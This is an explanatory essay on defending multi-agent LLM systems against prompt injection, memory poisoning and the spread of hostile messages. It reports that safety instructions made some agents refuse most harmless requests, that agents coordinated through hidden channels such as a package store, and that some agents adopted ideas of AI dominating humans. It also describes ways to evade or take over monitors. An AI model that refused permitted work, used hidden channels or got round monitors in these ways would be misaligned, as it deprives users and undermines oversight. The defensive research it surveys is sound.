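Whether mixing different models helps depends on whether agents can act without each other's approval. Suppose an attack fools one model 69% of the time and another never. The attack fails if both have to approve an action, but if either can act alone, the attacker only has to fool the weaker one. Running every agent on the stronger model would also stop this attack, but a new attack that fooled that model could then affect every agent. Models from different companies share many mistakes, so mixing them gives only partial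 protection.

### Which step each rule removes

The fake invoice takes the payment system from 000 to 100 when the reader files it, to 110 when the planner records an approval, and to 111 when the payment agent pays.

| Rule | Step removed | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the payment agent can send money | None | Prevents shortcuts such as 100 → 101, but the attack doesn't need one |
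| Agents sign their messages | None | The messages really do come from the right agents |
| A filter checks incoming documents | 000 → 100, but only when it spots the attack | Rejects some genuine invoices |
| Outside text can't count as a manager's approval | 100 → 110 | Managers need a separate, trusted way to approve invoices |
| Payment requires a manager's signature on the invoice number and amount | 110 → 111 | A manager has to sign every invoice |
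| Calls must go from reader to planner to payment agent | None | The attack follows the permitted order |
| The planner can't read the shared memory | 100 → 110 | Genuine invoices don't reach the planner either |
| Only verified agents can join | None | The outsider sends a document and never joins |
| A second planner on a different model must agree | None for certain | Makes 100 → 110 less likely |

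The two rules that reliably stop the fraud without stopping the company's business both check whether the approval came from a manager. The signature rule has the advantage of also blocking false approvals that get onto the record some other way, provided the payment agent's software enforces it. But a manager who signs two hundred invoices a day may sign a fake one.

### Lost meaning, hidden channels and new members

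A message can keep its label or signature while its meaning changes. Suppose a manager writes "pay invoice 417 once the goods arrive", and the planner records "manager approved invoice 417". The record correctly names the manager as the source but leaves out the condition. Yang and colleagues warn that a series of valid exchanges can become unsafe in this way when agents summarise or translate. Software can enforce a condition only if someone writes it in a form the software can check.

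Strict labels can block legitimate work. If everything an agent writes inherits the labels of everything it has read, a planner that has read one outside invoice can't write a trusted note until the company clears the planner's memory. Developers can let a language model decide which labels still apply, but an attacker may be able to influence that decision. *SafeFlow* prevents one such attack by not allowing a model's explanation to remove a label. An attacker could still try to stop the model from adding the label.

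Rules also apply only to channels the software controls. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, a language model checked text from the web for attacks. The attacker put the instruction inside a web address that the user pasted into the request, so the model never checked it. Trail of Bits recommends putting such checks in the software that coordinates the agents rather than in one agent. Even that wouldn't cover a channel the developers didn't know about, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

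The set of agents can also change during a run. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) points out that narrowing authority and revoking credentials don't determine what should happen to the rest of a chain when one of its agents is compromised. A graph drawn before the run doesn't include an agent created halfway through. Developers can exclude that agent or redraw the graph when hostile text may already be in the planner's memory. *AGENTCAP* defines delegation rules by agent type, so a new agent of a known type can have limits from the start, provided an attacker can't make it pass for a more privileged type.

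## Can an attack be detected, contained and undone in time?

If an attack gets past the rules on authority, information and connections, the defender has to notice and stop it before it does something irreversible, such as sending a payment or leaking a password. That requires

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from the start of the attack to the alarm, $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time the response takes, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the attack to the irreversible harm.

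Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, 20 of which can send money. A hostile message starts with one agent, and the number of agents carrying it doubles every five minutes. After an alarm, the company needs another five minutes to cut off all the carriers. If the message reaches agents at random, the results for a fast and a slow alarm are:

| Alarm after | Carriers cut off after | Agents reached | Chance that at least one can send money |
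|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 35 minutes | 128 | 94% |

Because the slow alarm takes three times as long, the message reaches 16 times as many agents. Slowing the spread can help about as much as a faster alarm. If the number of carriers doubled every ten minutes instead of every five, the message would reach only about 11 agents before the company with the slow alarm cut them off.

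Many attacks don't need to spread this far. A hijacking that passes through an orchestrator can reach, within a few messages and perhaps within seconds, an agent that runs code. An alarm helps against such an attack only if it comes before the agent acts.

### Finding the compromised agents

A monitor that reads each message separately may miss a pattern that involves several agents. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the group as a graph, with agents as points and their conversations as links. Software turns each agent's text and messages into lists of numbers. After every round of conversation, a graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours and estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. The software cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags, so that agent can still receive messages but can't send them.

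The researchers trained the network on recorded conversations in which they knew who the attackers were. In most tests with poisoned memories, it recognised attackers with more than 75% accuracy. A network trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups. With 65 agents, the share behaving maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%, and with 80 agents it fell from 23% to 2%.

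G-Safeguard didn't always help. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old model, attacks through tools succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four layouts tested. In the star layout, for example, the success rate rose from 17% to 25%. One possible reason is that it cut off honest agents that would have corrected the others.

G-Safeguard also needs labelled examples of attacks, which a defender may not have for a new kind of attack. The later detectors BlindGuard and XG-Guard instead learn what normal conversations look like and flag agents that depart from them. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) describes GUARDIAN, which compresses the whole graph and then tries to reconstruct it. An attack is likely to be in the parts it reconstructs badly. According to Yang and colleagues, newer methods such as CASPIAN, INFA-Guard and PropGuard also follow how harmful influence moves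 through the group. This could help a defender distinguish the source of an attack from honest agents that passed it on.

These detectors may work less well in other kinds of system. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) tested G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and other defences in a recommendation system whose agents represent users and items. In one test, the defences gave the item agents little protection except where connections were densest.

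All these methods need a record of who sent what to whom across the group. Even with a complete record, detectors that rely on surface features can fail. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that agents can sometimes coordinate in ways that nobody could distinguish from ordinary conversation, even by reading every message.

### Checking messages before delivery

Wang and colleagues concede that by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker, some agents are already compromised. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before its recipient reads it. It adds the message to a numerical model of the group, and a graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the agents over the next few rounds. The estimate is approximate because the software doesn't run the agents' language models.

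A second network, trained only on conversations without attacks, then tries to reconstruct the predicted result. It tends to do this badly for anything unfamiliar, so a large error suggests an attack. The threshold for an alarm is

$$\tau=m+k\times1.4826\times\text{MAD},$$

where $m$ is the median error in normal conversations, MAD is the median distance of those errors from $m$, and $k$ sets the sensitivity. If $m=10$, $\text{MAD}=2$ and $k=3$, the software raises an alarm at errors above about 18.9. It then blocks the message or, if someone altered it on the way, asks the sender to write it again. No agent loses its connections.

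Shi and colleagues compared the defences in groups of eight agents with three attack instances, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows averages over four layouts.

| Defence | Success of all attacks | Prompt injection only | Memory poisoning only | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 19.3% | 51.2% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 20.3% | 12.5% | 39.8% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.4% | 9.4% | 39.7% | 79.5% |
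| XG-Guard | 16.5% | 9.1% | 39.0% | 80.1% |
| SAIGuard | 5.4% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 89.8% |

SAIGuard was barely better than XG-Guard against prompt injection but far better against memory poisoning, perhaps because early checks matter most when a message has lasting effects. The prediction step may matter less. In a test on poisoned memories, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of hostile messages with it and 96.7% without it. The attacks came from earlier studies, so they weren't designed to evade SAIGuard.

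In the same test, 98.4% of the messages that SAIGuard flagged were hostile, but hostile messages are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If half the test messages were hostile, the figure implies that SAIGuard also flagged about 1.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a company with 10,000 messages a day, ten of them hostile, would get about 165 false alarms a day. Raising $k$ reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, and Shi and colleagues got the best results with values between 2 and 4. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (2021), which compares computer defences with immune systems, notes that fighting harmless arrivals can do as much harm as letting in dangerous ones.

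SAIGuard also needs more information than the other detectors. It needs access to each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages, as well as records of normal conversations to learn from. It only handles text, so it wouldn't catch an attack like *Agent Smith*, which spread through a picture.

### When the monitor is the target

Some attacks are visible only across several agents, so a monitor that watches a single agent can miss them. Suppose each agent has its own monitor, which raises an alarm after five warnings. If five agents each trigger two warnings, none of these monitors raises an alarm, but a shared monitor with the same threshold would, because it counts all ten. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes dedicated agents that watch the whole conversation and can flag, clean or block a message, or refer it to a person.

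The monitor's wide view of the system also makes it valuable to an attacker. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that records of how agents work together can show which agents the others depend on most. An attacker who controlled the monitor could do much more harm, for example by hiding an attack or quarantining honest agents. Yang and colleagues warn that broader monitoring can concentrate sensitive information and control in one place.

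A central monitor can become a single point of failure even if no attacker takes it over. If it has to approve every message and an attacker overloads it, the operator must either stop the group or let messages through unchecked. Software circuit breakers give attackers a similar way to cause an outage. According to *Challenges in cybersecurity*, a central defence has fewer communication channels for an attacker to exploit, but a distributed one suffers less damage if an attacker subverts part of it.

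One partial remedy is to let the monitor pause agents but not instruct them or use their tools. An attacker who took over the monitor could still stop the company's work, but couldn't use it to send a payment.

### Making every agent warier

Another option is to have the agents themselves watch for attacks. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a message meant to make the group run a reaction that would destroy the laboratory. They counted the group as resisting if no agent ordered the laboratory's robot to carry out the reaction.

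The researchers tried to make agents warier with either a safety instruction or a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious message. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the attack from spreading. The researchers separately tested how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests. The table shows averages for five GPT models, with 36 laboratory runs per model for each defence.

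| Defence | Groups that resisted the attack | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made groups safer but also made agents reject many harmless requests. The most extreme case was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which resisted every attack when given the active instruction but accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. Testing only security would have missed this drop. With GPT-3.5, however, the instructions lowered resistance from 86% to 72% and 67%.

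The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation on average, so greater wariness doesn't always make agents less cooperative. The active vaccine's small lead over the instructions could be due to chance. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. They also tested only one laboratory, one type of attack and models that are now old.

Newer models seem to need less help resisting attacks. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and then pass on to others. In teams of six coding agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea that AI should dominate humans, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible. Adding a short warning to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. The low infection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the warned agents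 also became less willing to accept legitimate requests.

### Quarantine

A defender who knows which agents are carrying a hostile message can stop them from passing it on by cutting their outgoing links. But the defender has to find nearly all of them. In the earlier example, eight agents carried the message after 15 minutes. If the company cut off only six, the other two would pass it on, and eight agents would be spreading it again ten minutes later.

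Papadopoulos and colleagues express the epidemic threshold as the average number of agents a carrier can meet before the defender has to isolate it. If carriers infect a quarter of the agents they meet, for example, that number is four. A detector that runs after every round can therefore contain an outbreak even if it misses some carriers at first, as long as it catches most of them soon enough.

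Quarantine also stops the isolated agent from contributing to the group's work, which Shi and colleagues note is especially harmful when the agent has a central role. An operator could instead pause the whole group, just as a halt paused trading in the flash crash. That avoids having to identify the carriers, but it stops every agent's work.

### What remains after the source is gone

Stopping the source of an attack does not return the system to a safe state. Yang and colleagues explain that the attack's effects may persist in other agents' memories, in files, and in credentials or authority that agents received during the attack. Agents created during the attack may have inherited some of these. In the payment example, the planner's approval can remain after the fake invoice is removed.

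Papadopoulos and colleagues tested chains of up to ten infections and wiped the agents' conversations between sessions, but some ideas survived in saved files. The ideas often changed as they spread. In one chain, the original message faded, but the infection kept spreading just as well.

This makes *tracing*, the first step in recovery, difficult. The defender has to find everything that came from the hostile input, including summaries, decisions and new agents, and a search for the original wording would miss paraphrases. The system therefore needs to have logged provenance before the attack began, in a record the attacker can't alter. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, which anchors its audit logs in a blockchain and can revoke agents' access across different systems. But a log can only help trace influence that passed through the channels it covers.

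*Revocation* means cancelling the approvals, credentials and permissions that came from the attack, and stopping any agents it created. It should usually come before cleaning up memory, since an agent still under the attacker's influence could put the hostile material back. Revocation can't recover a payment the agents have already made.

*EvolvAttack* (2026) shows that an attack can recover from a memory clean-up if its source is still active. The attackers had tampered with the model behind an agent that learns from its own past interactions. A clean-up in round 13 removed every hostile entry then in the agent's memory, but later interactions added new ones, and the attack eventually succeeded every time. Adding harmless entries once had no lasting effect because newer entries soon pushed them out. Adding them continuously didn't fully suppress the attack either.

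Hostile memories can also last when nobody has tampered with the model. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a document led agents to save a malicious rule in 2,517 of 2,520 runs. The agent retrieved the rule in all 2,160 runs where it could still use its memory in a later session. None of the tested defences stopped the agent from saving the rule. The filters checked text at an earlier stage and let the document through, so a check on what agents save might have done better.

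*Rollback* restores a copy of the system from before the attack. It can remove hostile memories that tracing missed, but it deletes legitimate work done since the copy was made. If an attack began on Monday and the company notices on Thursday, a full rollback loses three days of work. The company could restore only the affected records, but it would again depend on tracing to find them. The restored copy also has to be consistent, for the same reason that Chandy and Lamport's snapshots have to include messages in transit. If the company restores the planner's memory but leaves an old payment order in the queue, the payment agent may still send the money.

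The last step is *verification*, which means checking that the system is safe again. The company should check the property it wants to protect, not just whether the hostile text is gone. For example, software can run an exact check that every approval on record has a manager's signature.

Checking how the agents will behave is harder because their responses vary. If the company sends the repaired system 100 fake invoices and it rejects them all, such invoices could still succeed up to 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. The test also provides little evidence about other kinds of invoice. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention or containment. The two memory experiments cover only part of recovery, and neither shows that a group can trace an attack, revoke the authority it spread, restore its records and then withstand a new attempt.
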